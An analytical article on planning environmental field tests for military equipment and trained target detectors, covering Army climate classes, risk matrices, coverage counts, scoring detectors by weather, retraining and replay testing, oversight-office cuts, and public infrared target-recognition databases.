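The U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020) is the current edition of the regulation. Its purpose statement adopts a framework of global operational environments and analogues, defined by both climate and terrain. The title's change from "extreme climatic conditions" to "worldwide use" reflects the same shift. The 19 environments, the tundra figures and the risk ratings below come from the 2008 draft and aren't necessarily current Army rules.

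### The risk matrix

No program can afford to test everything in 19 environments, so the draft includes a way to set priorities. Planners rate how likely each factor is to occur at a severe level in each of the four global environments, from 1 (not likely) to 5 (near certain for long periods). They also rate how vulnerable a class of equipment is to that factor, from 1 to 5, and multiply the two ratings. A product of 20 to 25 means a high probability of problems, 12 to 19 a medium one, and 1 to 11 a low one.

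Ryerson and colleagues work through small arms and automatic weapons. Mud rates 4 for likelihood in the humid tropics and 5 for the weapons' vulnerability, so the risk is 20, which is high. Fog rates only 1 for vulnerability, because it doesn't stop a rifle from firing, so its risk never exceeds 3. (Four of the 88 products in their matrix are slightly wrong, with 2 × 5 given as 8, but all four stay in the low band.)

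A camera that looks for vehicles would have very different vulnerabilities. The likelihoods behind the following table come from the draft, but the vulnerability ratings are invented for illustration:

| Factor | Vulnerability | Polar | Humid temperate | Dry | Humid tropical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, ice fog, whiteout | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Dust | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Snow or ice on the ground | 4 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
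| Dense vegetation | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Solar radiation | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Mud | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Based on the high scores, testers would take this camera to polar snow, desert dust and sun, and tropical forest. Those are sensible places to test it, and the Army already has a test center for each. The humid temperate environment has no high score, although five of its six risks are medium. According to the draft, several medium risks together may amount to a high one, but it includes no rule for combining them.

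Multiplying the ratings can understate the risk from uncommon conditions such as fog. The draft never rates fog above 3 for likelihood, so even a camera that detects nothing in fog can score no more than 15. Tolerating a rare nuisance is reasonable for a rifle, but a perception system that fails completely in an uncommon condition may need at least a test that shows how it fails, for instance whether it reports that its view is blocked or reports an empty road.

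The vulnerability rating is harder to set for a trained model than for a rifle. Planners often base it on how similar equipment has performed, and rifles of similar design tend to jam in similar mud. But two detectors with the same camera can perform very differently in snow if only one was trained on images of snow. Retraining could also change a detector's rating without any change to the hardware. The matrix could still be useful for the lens, housing and processor, but the software would need separate ratings, which testers would have to revise with each new version.

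### Finding a place that looks like another

Under the draft's scheme, two areas in the same operating environment count as analogues, wherever they are. If an army can't test in the desert where it expects to fight, it tests in an accessible desert of the same class.

The Desert Research Institute in Nevada set out to refine this in three tiers. The first consisted of 15 world maps of features such as landforms, dust potential and permafrost. The second would compare a region of interest with similar land under U.S. control, and the third would examine individual vehicle courses and sites. McDonald and colleagues warned that the world maps were too coarse for site-specific work. An area shown in one color can contain dunes, gravel plains and a river.

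During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Southwest Asia was the obvious region to study. The institute's researchers looked for the terrain in the United States that most resembled it, mapped the region's landforms, and used soil and geological data to match them with landforms at Yuma. Their presentation shows a landform map of central Afghanistan beside a vehicle test course at the proving ground. This approach is sound for trucks, because gravel of the same size on the same kind of slope should shake a truck in much the same way and produce similar dust.

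The match is weaker for a camera. Yuma's gravel may look like Kabul's, but Kabul has snowy winters and Yuma doesn't. A test course may also lack the mud-brick walls and irrigated fields of an Afghan valley, which a detector could mistake for a vehicle, or it could miss a vehicle in front of them.

A camouflage study that McDonald and colleagues describe came closer to what a camera tester needs. Several Army organizations, including the cold-regions laboratory and the soldier-equipment center at Natick, Massachusetts, had to decide where to test camouflage, so they drew up a hierarchy of environmental elements for locating analogues. Whether camouflage works depends on how it looks against its surroundings, so the sites had to look like the regions of interest, which soil chemistry alone can't guarantee. But a detection model may rely on details that people overlook, so it may perform differently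 on two hillsides that look alike to an observer. Testers can find out only by running it on images from both.

Sometimes no suitable look-alike site is available. When Ryerson and colleagues wrote, the Army had environmental test centers in six locations: Fort Greely, Yuma, Aberdeen in Maryland, Hawaii, Panama and Honduras. They represented only four of the 19 environments, because the last three were all broadly rainforest. None was tundra, since even Fort Greely is subarctic. The Army's major installations have plenty of hot continental, subtropical and desert land but little Mediterranean, savanna or rainforest land.

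Testers don't always accept a site just because it is in the right climate class, either. The draft puts Hawaii in the rainforest environment, but Robert Dunn of the tropical center doesn't count it as tropical for testing.

Adding land is slow. Army Times' *Army training sites don't simulate future battlefields* (2025) reports that environmental, economic and political objections make it hard to find large enough training grounds with the right terrain, such as forest. When Camp Shelby in Mississippi tried to use national forest in the early 1990s, its environmental impact statement drew more than 2,000 comments. The article is about training, but testers need much the same kind of land.

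### What a camera tester would still have to record

The draft's factors include many that affect images, and someone planning a data collection could do worse than start with them. They were chosen to describe a region over a year, though, and a camera records one scene at one moment. The tundra table shows the gap:

| Factor | Value for tundra | What a camera tester also needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
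| Fog, ice fog and whiteout | 32 days a year | Which of the three it was, how dense, and at what hour |
| Visibility | 13 miles on average | How often it falls below the camera's working range |
| Snow cover | Persistent | Whether the snow is fresh, crusted, dirty or patchy |
| Vegetation | Grass, sedges, brush | Its color and height on the day |
| Temperature | −53°C to 29°C | The difference between the target and the ground behind it |

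The main problem is that averages hide the variation in conditions at a site. A mean visibility of 13 miles would be excellent for almost any ground camera, but military systems also have to work when visibility is far below the mean. "Persistent" snow could describe both an even white sheet in January and the brown and white patches of a thaw, and a detector may handle one far better than the other.

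Air temperature is a poor substitute for thermal contrast. According to the handbook, the ground on very hot days becomes 15 to 30°C warmer than the air, depending on sun, wind and how heat moves through the soil. At an air temperature of 49°C, the ground could therefore be 64 to 79°C. A vehicle at 70°C would look warmer than ground at 64°C and colder than ground at 79°C, with thermal crossover in between.

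The scheme also omits the angle of the sun, which varies with latitude within a single environment. At Yuma, at about 33° north, the noon sun in late December stands about 34° above the horizon. In the same class of desert at 20° north, in the Sahara, it stands about 47° above the horizon. A truck three meters tall then casts a shadow 4.5 meters long at Yuma and 2.8 meters long in the Sahara. The scheme also leaves out the fine texture of the ground and the state of the leaves. A truck hidden by leaves in a deciduous forest in July may be visible in the same place in November.

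Testers could record most of this with simple equipment. Sun angle can be calculated from time and position, and a photograph and a few thermometers would record much of the rest. McDonald and colleagues proposed a set of reference sites with thorough soil surveys and continuous monitoring of heat and moisture, partly as places to check sensors. Fixed cameras running all year at those sites would show how the appearance of the same ground changes. The Desert Research Institute also has an online map with climate and environmental layers, where planners can select a military command's area and look up test centers for it.

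### Counting the cells

A tester can use the operating environments as one dimension of a coverage grid, which lists all the combinations of conditions that the tester might sample. A grid with the 19 environments, four seasons, four lighting periods (dawn, midday, dusk and night) and five weather states (clear, overcast, rain, falling snow, and fog or dust) would have 19 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,520 cells.

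Suppose a campaign visits three sites in different climates, each in one season, and works in all four lighting periods and two kinds of weather at each site. It fills 3 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 24 cells, or 1.6 percent of the grid, although it would be a respectable and expensive campaign by ordinary standards. If the team stayed at the same three sites all year and met every kind of weather at every time of day, it would still fill only 240 cells, or 16 percent.

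These percentages are rough, partly because some cells describe conditions that can't occur. Snow doesn't fall in a lowland rainforest, which removes 16 cells, and at high latitudes the sun stays below the horizon at noon in midwinter. A wet and a dry season would also describe the tropical year better than four seasons. The sea, one of the 19 environments, is irrelevant to a camera on a truck, and leaving it out removes another 80 cells.

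A more serious objection is that cells differ in importance. A planner can give each cell a weight equal to the share of operating hours expected in it, then measure coverage like this:

weighted coverage = total weight of the sampled cells ÷ total weight of all cells

Suppose an army expects 40 percent of its camera's use to be in hot desert, spread evenly over the year, and expects 90 percent of the summer hours there to be clear or dusty. A summer visit to Yuma that samples both states in all four lighting periods fills eight cells, about 0.5 percent of the grid, but its weighted coverage is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 9 percent.

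The weights are only as reliable as the forecast of where the camera will be used. An American planner in 1979 would have put most of the weight on central Europe, leaving the camera largely untested for the desert wars that followed. Weighting by hours also gives too little weight to cells that are rare but dangerous. It is probably best to report both figures and state the weights, so that others can substitute their own.

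Either way, a filled cell means only that the team was there once in those conditions. Another test at Yuma at noon on a clear summer day, on different ground or with different vehicles, might give a different result.

### Pairwise coverage

Software testers also have too many combinations to test, and one of their solutions is pairwise coverage, the simplest form of combinatorial coverage. They require every pair of values from two different factors to occur together in at least one test, but don't try to test every full combination. A single desert test at Yuma, at midday in summer and in clear weather, covers six pairs: desert and summer, desert and midday, desert and clear weather, summer and midday, summer and clear weather, and midday and clear weather.

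The grid above contains 303 pairs. Suppose that the 24-cell campaign goes to Yuma in summer and meets clear sky and dust, to Fort Greely in winter and meets clear sky and snow, and to Panama in autumn and meets overcast and rain. It covers 59 pairs, or 19 percent:

| Pair of factors | Possible pairs | Covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment and season | 76 | 3 |
| Environment and light | 76 | 12 |
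| Environment and weather | 95 | 6 |
| Season and light | 16 | 12 |
| Season and weather | 20 | 6 |
| Light and weather | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 303 | 59 |

This count is more useful to a planner than the 1.6 percent figure alone. The campaign covered every kind of weather at every time of day, but it covered each environment in only one season, and 73 pairs of environment and season are missing. Returning to Yuma in winter would help fill these gaps, while staying longer at night would not.

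Covering all 303 pairs takes at least 95 tests, because each of the 19 environments must be tested in each of the five weather states. A careful schedule can do it in exactly 95, or 6 percent of the grid, if we ignore the pairs that can't occur. This would be a large saving in software testing, where each test costs about the same, but much of the cost of field testing is travel. Each environment must still be tested in every season, so the 95 tests require 76 separate visits, as many as the full grid, though each visit is shorter.

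Pairwise testing also assumes that one or two settings are usually enough to trigger a fault. Experience suggests this is true of conventional software, but there is less reason to expect it of a trained model, whose errors may depend on many features of the image at once. A detector might handle every pair of low sun, wet ground and autumn leaves, but fail when all three produce glare among brown patches the color of a truck. Testers can instead require every combination of three factors, but that takes at least 19 × 5 × 4 = 380 tests on this grid.

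A planner with less money could use the draft's four global environments instead of the 19. Twenty well-chosen tests on 16 visits would then cover every pair. But the four environments are coarser, so a summer visit to the spruce forest around Fort Greely would count as a summer visit to treeless tundra.

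## What changes when the equipment under test is a trained model

Suppose an army wants to know whether a trained detector using a patrol vehicle's camera can find trucks up to two kilometers away, in both summer desert and northern winter. A test center already has much of what this trial needs, including ranges, surveyed courses, position loggers and forecasters. But vehicle testers care about the landscape mainly because it shakes, heats or clogs the vehicle, whereas here it is also the detector's input. Testers therefore have to plan what will be in the camera's view and record exactly which software version processed the images.

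### From intended use to field data

Testers begin by stating the conditions of intended use. A vehicle specification already lists temperatures, slopes and surfaces. For a trained detector, testers must add whatever changes the image, such as target types, ranges, ground cover and light. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists dozens of such factors, including sun angle, snow, ground color, wildlife and bystanders. It estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers cannot cover them all, so they should also state the conditions in which soldiers should not rely on the system.

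The statement also needs minimum scores for both missed targets and false alarms. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector whose contractor earns an incentive when the detector catches attacks. The contractor would then train it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, and false alarms might rise until the detector was useless on real missions.

Test centers already schedule around heat, cold and rain, but they should also time tests of a detector to changes in how the ground looks, such as a patchy thaw or the weeks just after the leaves fall. Testers need to know where the developers collected their training images, because a range that supplied some of them won't show how the model performs in a new place. The Department of Defense warns that a test set very similar to the training data reveals little about new conditions, while a very different one may make the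 model fail without teaching anyone much. Its manual on operational testing therefore calls for an independent test set that mixes familiar and new kinds of examples and is withheld from the developers.

Most of the targets in a detector test have to be added to what a vehicle test already includes. In a vehicle test, the vehicle is the item under test, and one log of its position is enough. A detector test needs other vehicles to detect, both parked and moving, at several ranges and angles, with some behind brush. It also needs empty scenes and objects the detector might mistake for targets, such as sheds and civilian trucks, to measure false alarms.

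Each target's recorded position has to be accurate. A three-meter error hardly matters in a road log, but if it shifts the ground-truth box for a seven-meter truck by three meters along the truck's length, a perfect detection and that box share only 40% of their combined area. The usual rule requires half, so the scorer would count the correct detection as a false alarm and the truck as missed.

Testers of a trained model log weather and light with every frame. The test center's meteorologists supply most of the measurements, but someone has to match them to the images. If weather readings are a minute apart, a camera that takes 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames between them, and a snow shower can begin and end in that time. A weather station beside the camera may also miss a squall halfway to the target. A second visibility sensor near the targets would help, as would a written note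 on the state of the snow.

Finally, testers freeze the model version. Vehicle engineers already record which parts they fitted. For a detector, the record must cover the model's weights, the confidence threshold, the image processing, the camera settings and the processor. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for other hardware, so they should test the version that will run on the vehicle. Test plans must also explain how often developers train the model and whether they do so during test events. If developers install an improved model between a clear-weather test on Monday and a snow test on Thursday, testers can't tell whether the snow or the new model caused a difference in scores.

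Some systems continue to learn in use, and stopping that learning would remove part of what the army is buying. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems only a snapshot. It gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first, but it could matter a great deal where the ground is brown. A system that keeps learning may also forget its training for rare situations as it adapts to common ones.

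### Scoring by condition

Suppose the team collects 10,000 frames, each containing one truck, and the detector finds 95 percent of the trucks. Sorting the frames by weather gives these invented results:

| Weather | Frames | Trucks found | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% |
| Overcast | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Falling snow | 500 | 300 | 60% |
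| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The detector misses two in five trucks in falling snow, but only 5 percent of the frames have falling snow. Finding every truck in those frames would raise the overall detection rate by just two points, to 97 percent.

The average also depends on which frames the team recorded. With another 10,000 clear frames at the same 98 percent, the overall rate would rise to 96.5 percent with no change to the model. This is a hazard at a site like Yuma, where clear frames are easy to collect. The Department of Defense lists overestimated capability among the risks of testing only in ideal conditions.

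Testers can instead weight each rate by expected use. For a winter deployment with 40 percent clear weather, 25 percent overcast, 5 percent rain and 30 percent snow, the expected detection rate is:

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.857

This 86 percent is a better forecast for that deployment, but a commander planning a patrol in a snowstorm needs to know the 60 percent figure. A sensible requirement would set a minimum for each important condition as well as for the average.

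The 60 percent is uncertain because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The 500 snow frames might come from five drives past a truck, with 100 frames each. If the detector found the truck throughout three drives and missed it throughout two, the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information) is closer to 5 than to 500. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. The team has good reason to worry about snow but can only roughly estimate how often the detector fails in it.

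A detector could also score the same 60 percent by finding each truck in most frames and briefly losing it in others. A crew might hardly notice these gaps, but two trucks that never appear on the display could get them killed. Testers should therefore also report how many trucks the detector found at all, and at what range it first found them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

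Sorting by weather can still hide a worse problem within a category, such as failing to detect white trucks in snow at dusk. The Department of Defense expects systems with trained models to need separate tests of average and worst-case performance. Standard experimental designs rely on interpolation, so they tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. Testers can look for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. If the detector misses a white truck at dusk, they move it closer, turn it sideways or wait for better light until the detector finds it. Software can automate this search, but all the tools the guidebook describes need an approved simulation.

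### Deciding what a failure means

When an axle breaks, engineers can examine the pieces. A missed truck leaves only the recording, so testers have to work out which part of the system was at fault. A useful check is to look at the raw frame and then run it through the same model version again:

| What testers find | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice or dirt on the window | Hardware | Heater, wiper or new housing |
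| No trace of the truck in a clean image | Limit of the sensor | Another sensor, or a limit on use |
| A visible truck, missed again on the rerun | Trained model | More training images, then a new test |
| A visible truck, found on the rerun | Timing, dropped frames or an overloaded processor | Repair and a live retest |

A vehicle test center has long experience with the hardware faults. Checking the other rows requires stored images and people who understand the software. "No trace" should mean more than that a person can't see the truck, since a model may be able to use contrast too faint for the eye.

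Correct detections need checking too, because a model may be relying on the wrong cue. The Department of Defense describes a vision component that might respond to a certain shade of red instead of to stop signs. In a snow test, a detector could similarly respond to tracks instead of trucks, because crews who drive the target trucks into position leave tracks that lead to every target. Testers could digitally remove the truck from some frames, or make tracks that lead to no truck, and see whether the detector still reports one.

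If the failure lies in the model, the army can retrain it, accept the risk or restrict its use. It can also add what the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance, in which a monitor continuously checks the model's input and switches to a simpler, more dependable model, or to a person, when the input looks unfamiliar. This could make a system that performs poorly in snow acceptable, but testers would have to check that the monitor detects snow in time, that the switch works and that the alternative performs well enough.

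### A retrained model is a different test item

An axle that has passed a test keeps the same design afterward, but retraining a detector changes its learned numbers and may give it different weaknesses. Suppose the new version finds all 7,000 trucks in the clear frames, up from 6,860, but only 160 of the 500 in snow, down from 300. Its rate in snow has fallen from 60 to 32 percent, but its overall rate is still 95 percent because it still finds 9,500 trucks in total. According to the manual, even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model, because training involves chance.

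Testers need to justify applying earlier results to a changed system, and how strong that justification is depends on what changed. If developers changed only the software, tests of the window heater still apply. If they changed only the confidence threshold, testers can recompute the old scores exactly, provided they kept the detections below the old threshold. If developers retrained the model on new desert images, the earlier winter results suggest that it may still work in snow, but testers need new evidence that it has not become worse there.

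A model can be retrained many times between one winter test and the next. Retraining took one day in RACER, an off-road driving program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. A team that retrains every week produces 52 versions a year, and a two-week winter test with a frozen model covers only one of them. Waiting for winter before each release would keep known faults in service. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, Department of Defense policy requires a demonstration that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

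The cheapest way to deal with this mismatch is to rerun stored field recordings. Testers run every new version on the same winter images and compare its results with the old version's for each frame and each truck. They need the raw sensor data because compressed video may have lost faint detail. Storage is affordable, because a thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, two bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 71 gigabytes an hour. Such a test would detect the fall from 60 to 32 percent within hours.

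Stored recordings become less useful for testing as they are reused. If developers see the score for every weekly version and keep the changes that raise it, they gradually fit the model to the snowstorms in those recordings. Withholding the images only reduces this problem, because the scores still give developers some guidance. According to the manual, the independent test set should also grow over time, so each winter's campaign should add new recordings, with some reserved for major releases.

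A partial retest in the field costs more. Testers repeat only the conditions where the change is most likely to have affected performance or where the old version barely passed. If they need snow in July, they could go to the Southern Hemisphere or a high mountain range, though the ground and vegetation there may differ from Alaska's. Or they could use recordings for snow and test the new version live in whatever weather is available, to check that the camera, processor and display still work together.

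The army can also limit use until the next season. It might release the new version for desert units and keep the old one in the north, or require a soldier to confirm every report during snowfall. The manual calls for the ability to revert to an earlier version if problems appear. These limits work only if crews know about and can follow them, which may be difficult when a storm arrives during a mission.

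For most updates, the best compromise is probably to run existing recordings through the updated model and temporarily limit its use in poorly tested conditions. A new camera or a completely new model would justify waiting for a winter test. Testing continues after the army fields the system, and the Department of Defense warns that programs will have to keep and fund test teams and equipment that they might otherwise have cut by then.

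### Replayed recordings and live tests

Testers can evaluate a new version of a detector by replaying recorded footage if the detector's output doesn't affect the camera. For example, a truck passing a camera on a fixed mast drives the same way whether or not the software reports it, so the recording contains the images the new version would have received. Replay also keeps the light, snowflakes and shadows identical, which testers can't do in a second live test.

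A driverless vehicle's decisions determine what it sees next. Suppose a new version of its model mistakes a shadow for a ditch and steers ten degrees to the left, where the old version drove straight on during the recording. At five meters a second, the vehicle will be about 1.7 meters off the recorded path after two seconds. If its camera has a 60-degree field of view, the turn alone puts about a sixth of the image outside the recorded view. The recording has no pictures of that area, so it can't show whether the vehicle would recover or crash.

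Replay can make such a system look better or worse than it is. After each mistake, the recording continues along the original path, so one error can't lead to another. But a live vehicle might slow down to get a better view of an object when its identification is uncertain, which replay doesn't allow. The same problem affects tests of a drone that turns or zooms its camera toward a possible target, and any test in which the enemy reacts to being found.

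Running the new software on a vehicle while a person or the old version drives provides fresh images, but the new version still has no control over which images it receives. Simulation lets the system act and see the consequences. The Department of Defense envisions running trillions of simulated scenarios faster than real time, though these are useful only if the simulated snow looks and behaves enough like real snow. The department describes a gradual progression from purely digital simulation to simulation with real hardware, then to prototypes and near-production systems.

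If a vehicle recognizes obstacles well in replayed winter images and steers well in a live summer test, testers still don't know what it will do when it detects an obstacle late through falling snow and has to brake on ice. To find out, they need a live winter test or a very good simulation.

### Official guidance and cuts to the test offices

The Department of Defense's guidance on AI-enabled systems supports most of these steps but leaves the amount of testing to judgment. It has four steps of its own: evaluate the data, the model, the complete system and then its performance after fielding. The first question is whether the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. According to the guidebook, measures for comparing a dataset with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so expert judgment will probably have to suffice until later tests produce results.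 A program could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still omit an important season.

The manual on operational testing focuses on supervised learning (training on labeled examples), which most detectors use. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it may not cover some driving software. It also calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". DOT&E plans to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, so these rules may change.

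The office has lost much of its staff since it issued the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land and expeditionary warfare group fell from 19 positions to 4, then rose to 5. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

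Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in saying so, but the staffing figures make their concern credible. Faster purchasing adds to the concern. According to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programs by February 2026.

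The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the manual makes responsible for AI test methods and best practices, has become the Super Intelligence Office. Experts have called for it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

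Outsiders now also have more trouble finding evaluation reports, where they would look for signs that bad weather, or a lack of it, had limited a test. DOT&E removed its public reports from its website in the summer of 2026, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon said it had acted to strengthen operational security. The watchdog group POGO found that the annual reports were still on the site on August 17, but unlinked, and published its own copies.

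## Instrumented field collections behind target recognition databases

Test reports may be hard to get, but military laboratories have published several image databases for automatic target recognition (ATR), the machine detection and classification of military objects in sensor data. Each comes from a field campaign in which a team put known vehicles in front of cameras or radars and recorded the vehicles' positions. Anyone with the data can train a detector, count its mistakes and look for their causes. Published scores are often close to 100 percent, largely because researchers test models on the same few scenes used for training.

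### Filming a vehicle from every side

The best-known public collection in the mid-wave infrared is the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database, made by the U.S. Army's night-vision laboratory. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) reports that each vehicle was driven in a circle at 10 miles an hour while cameras recorded it for one minute at 30 frames a second. The team repeated this at every 500 meters from 1,000 to 5,000 meters, by day and at night, which produced 18 infrared videos, or 32,400 frames, for each vehicle.

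A vehicle driving in a circle shows the camera every side without a turntable, and its range stays almost constant. On a circle 100 meters across, the vehicle is never more than 50 meters nearer or farther than the center, which is 5 percent of the range at one kilometer and 1 percent at five kilometers.

Published accounts of the circle are not quite consistent. Safdar and colleagues give its size as 100 meters, while *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes the vehicle completing two circles in each video. At 10 miles an hour, a vehicle covers about 268 meters in a minute, which is 85 percent of a lap if the circle is 100 meters across. To complete two laps in that time, the circle would have to be about 43 meters across. The ground-truth files are a better source for the exact geometry.

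According to DSIAC, the Pentagon information center that distributes the database, the collection includes ground truth, weather data, photographs of the targets and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background. Researchers can use these records to check whether a detector missed a truck because the truck was far away, facing the camera, or no warmer than the sand behind it.

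### An unnamed desert in 2006

*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao, 2023) lists the ten vehicles in the database as a pickup, a sport utility vehicle, a towed gun and seven armored vehicles of Soviet design, including the T72 tank. Some researchers count nine vehicles, because the gun always appears with the MT-LB, an armored tractor that was presumably towing it. The database also has videos of people walking slowly and quickly.

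DSIAC's description doesn't say where or when the collection took place. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, date it to 2006. That fits a notice from SENSIAC, an earlier distributor, announcing unlimited public release from August 1, 2008. Safdar and colleagues place the collection in a desert. Kwan, Chou and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos*, noticed dust behind moving vehicles and air turbulence from desert heat. None of these sources names the site or the month. Yuma and several other ranges in the American Southwest would be obvious choices for an Army team.

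Accounts of the database's size also differ. Sami and colleagues count 189 infrared and 97 visible-light videos. At 1,800 frames each, that makes 340,200 infrared and 174,600 visible-light frames, or 514,800 in total. *FDCT* (2025) gives the same two numbers with the bands swapped. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) gives 600,000 images. Papers usually give the shortest range as 1,000 meters, but *Multi-Channel CNN-based Object Detection for Enhanced Situation Awareness* (2017) gives 500 meters, which may be the shortest range for human targets.

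Most users work with only part of the data. Kwan and colleagues left out everything beyond 3,500 meters because the targets were too small. Mital and colleagues used only night images from 1,000 to 2,000 meters. Two papers can therefore report scores "on the DSIAC database" without sharing any test images.

### Earlier infrared collections

The Comanche set consists of 1,225 long-wave infrared images that an Army team collected at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, in April 1992. Each image shows one or two targets against hilly, wooded ground. *Automated Target Acquisition for the DEMO III Program* (Der, Chan and colleagues, 2002) lists the ground truth: the target's type, its center in the image, its range, the direction it faces and the camera's downward angle.

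Der and colleagues used these images to build a detector for a robotic scout vehicle. They distrusted methods that learn from examples, because such methods commonly perform much worse when their training data cover few sensors, terrains and conditions. Their detector instead combined seven simple measurements, such as the value of the brightest pixel in a 7-by-3-meter rectangle and how much warmer the rectangle was than its surroundings.

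The detector was tuned only on the Hunter Liggett images and then run on images from two other sites. Images from Grayling, Michigan, in August 1992 were about as difficult as the training images. Images from Yuma in July 1992 were much harder. Many patches of desert looked hotter than the targets, so a rule that looks for the hottest object works poorly there.

Der and colleagues concluded that their detector was not sensitive to the background on which they had tuned it. The Michigan result supports that conclusion, but the Yuma result is harder to interpret because they didn't tune a second version on Yuma images. We can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the desert and how much from tuning the detector in California.

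The Army Research Laboratory and its contractor Sanders compared two infrared bands at Fort A.P. Hill, Virginia, in July and September 1998. They mounted a mid-wave and a long-wave camera, with matching lenses and pixel sizes, side by side on a motorized mount. *Analysis of Dual-Band Infrared Imagery from the Multidomain Smart Sensor Field Test* (Goldberg, Fisher and colleagues, 2002) reports more than 1,200 images from each camera. The targets were a tank, a truck, a Humvee and two armored carriers, at ranges from about 1.2 to 4.2 kilometers. The team logged the vehicles' positions by GPS and recorded the weather.

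These tests controlled the viewing angle less precisely than the later database, since drivers turned their vehicles in steps of 22 degrees that they judged by eye. But they sampled more of what makes targets hard to see. The team hid vehicles behind practice smoke and drove them over a course with foliage and clutter. Fog and a thunderstorm then arrived on their own, and the better camera depended on the conditions:

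| Condition | Mid-wave camera | Long-wave camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice smoke | Targets partly hidden | Targets clear |
| Ground fog before dawn, visibility 1.8 km | Little affected | Tree line invisible beyond about 2 km |
| Light rain at night after the storm | Badly degraded | Degraded, but less |

The mid-wave camera did better in fog, and the long-wave camera did better in smoke and rain. If the team had stopped after the smoke tests, it might have recommended the long-wave camera for all bad weather. But each kind of weather occurred only once or twice, so these results are observations from particular nights rather than measured rates.

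The rain images also show why testers need to record what a vehicle has been doing. At two kilometers, one armored carrier with its engine running was clearly recognizable in the mid-wave image, while another that had stood idle for about two hours was barely visible. Without a record of this, an analyst might have blamed the difference on the vehicles' shape or paint.

### A fall from 0.996 to 0.377

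Safdar and colleagues used the night-vision database to test a detector called YOLOatr. They started with YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector for everyday images, added a component for finding small objects, changed how the detector combines coarse and fine detail, and randomly altered the training images. They trained it on 8,064 infrared frames of four vehicles at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kilometers, by day and night.

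The modified YOLOv5s scored 0.996 mAP on other frames from the four ranges used in training, but 0.377 on frames from 3 kilometers, 500 meters beyond the farthest training range. The unmodified YOLOv5s fell from 0.994 to 0.263, so the modifications reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. The paper's abstract mentions only the 0.996 score.

| Vehicle | Average precision at training ranges | Average precision at 3 km |
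| --- | --- | --- |
| T72 tank | 0.997 | 0.622 |
| Sport utility vehicle | 0.994 | 0.393 |
| Pickup | 0.995 | 0.163 |
| All four vehicles (mAP) | 0.996 | 0.377 |

The mean implies that the fourth vehicle, which the paper calls a BRDM2 in one place and a BTR70 in another, scored about 0.33 at 3 kilometers. Overall precision at that range was 0.51 and recall was 0.44, so about half of the detector's reports were wrong and it missed more than half of the vehicles. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank did best because it is larger and gives off more heat.

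This loss can't be attributed simply to a new environment, because range changes several things at once. At 3 kilometers a vehicle looks five-sixths as long as it does at 2.5 and covers about 69 percent as many pixels. Turbulence blurs it more because there is more air between it and the camera, and it stands on a different patch of ground. Safdar and colleagues mention smaller targets, lost detail and changed clutter as probable reasons, but their experiment can't separate these effects.

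Some evidence suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. During training, Safdar and colleagues randomly enlarged or shrank the images by up to 30 percent. A vehicle at 2.5 kilometers, shrunk by 30 percent, looks as small as one at about 3.6 kilometers, so the detector had probably trained on vehicles as small as those in the test. But shrinking an image does not add the blur caused by another 500 meters of hot air.

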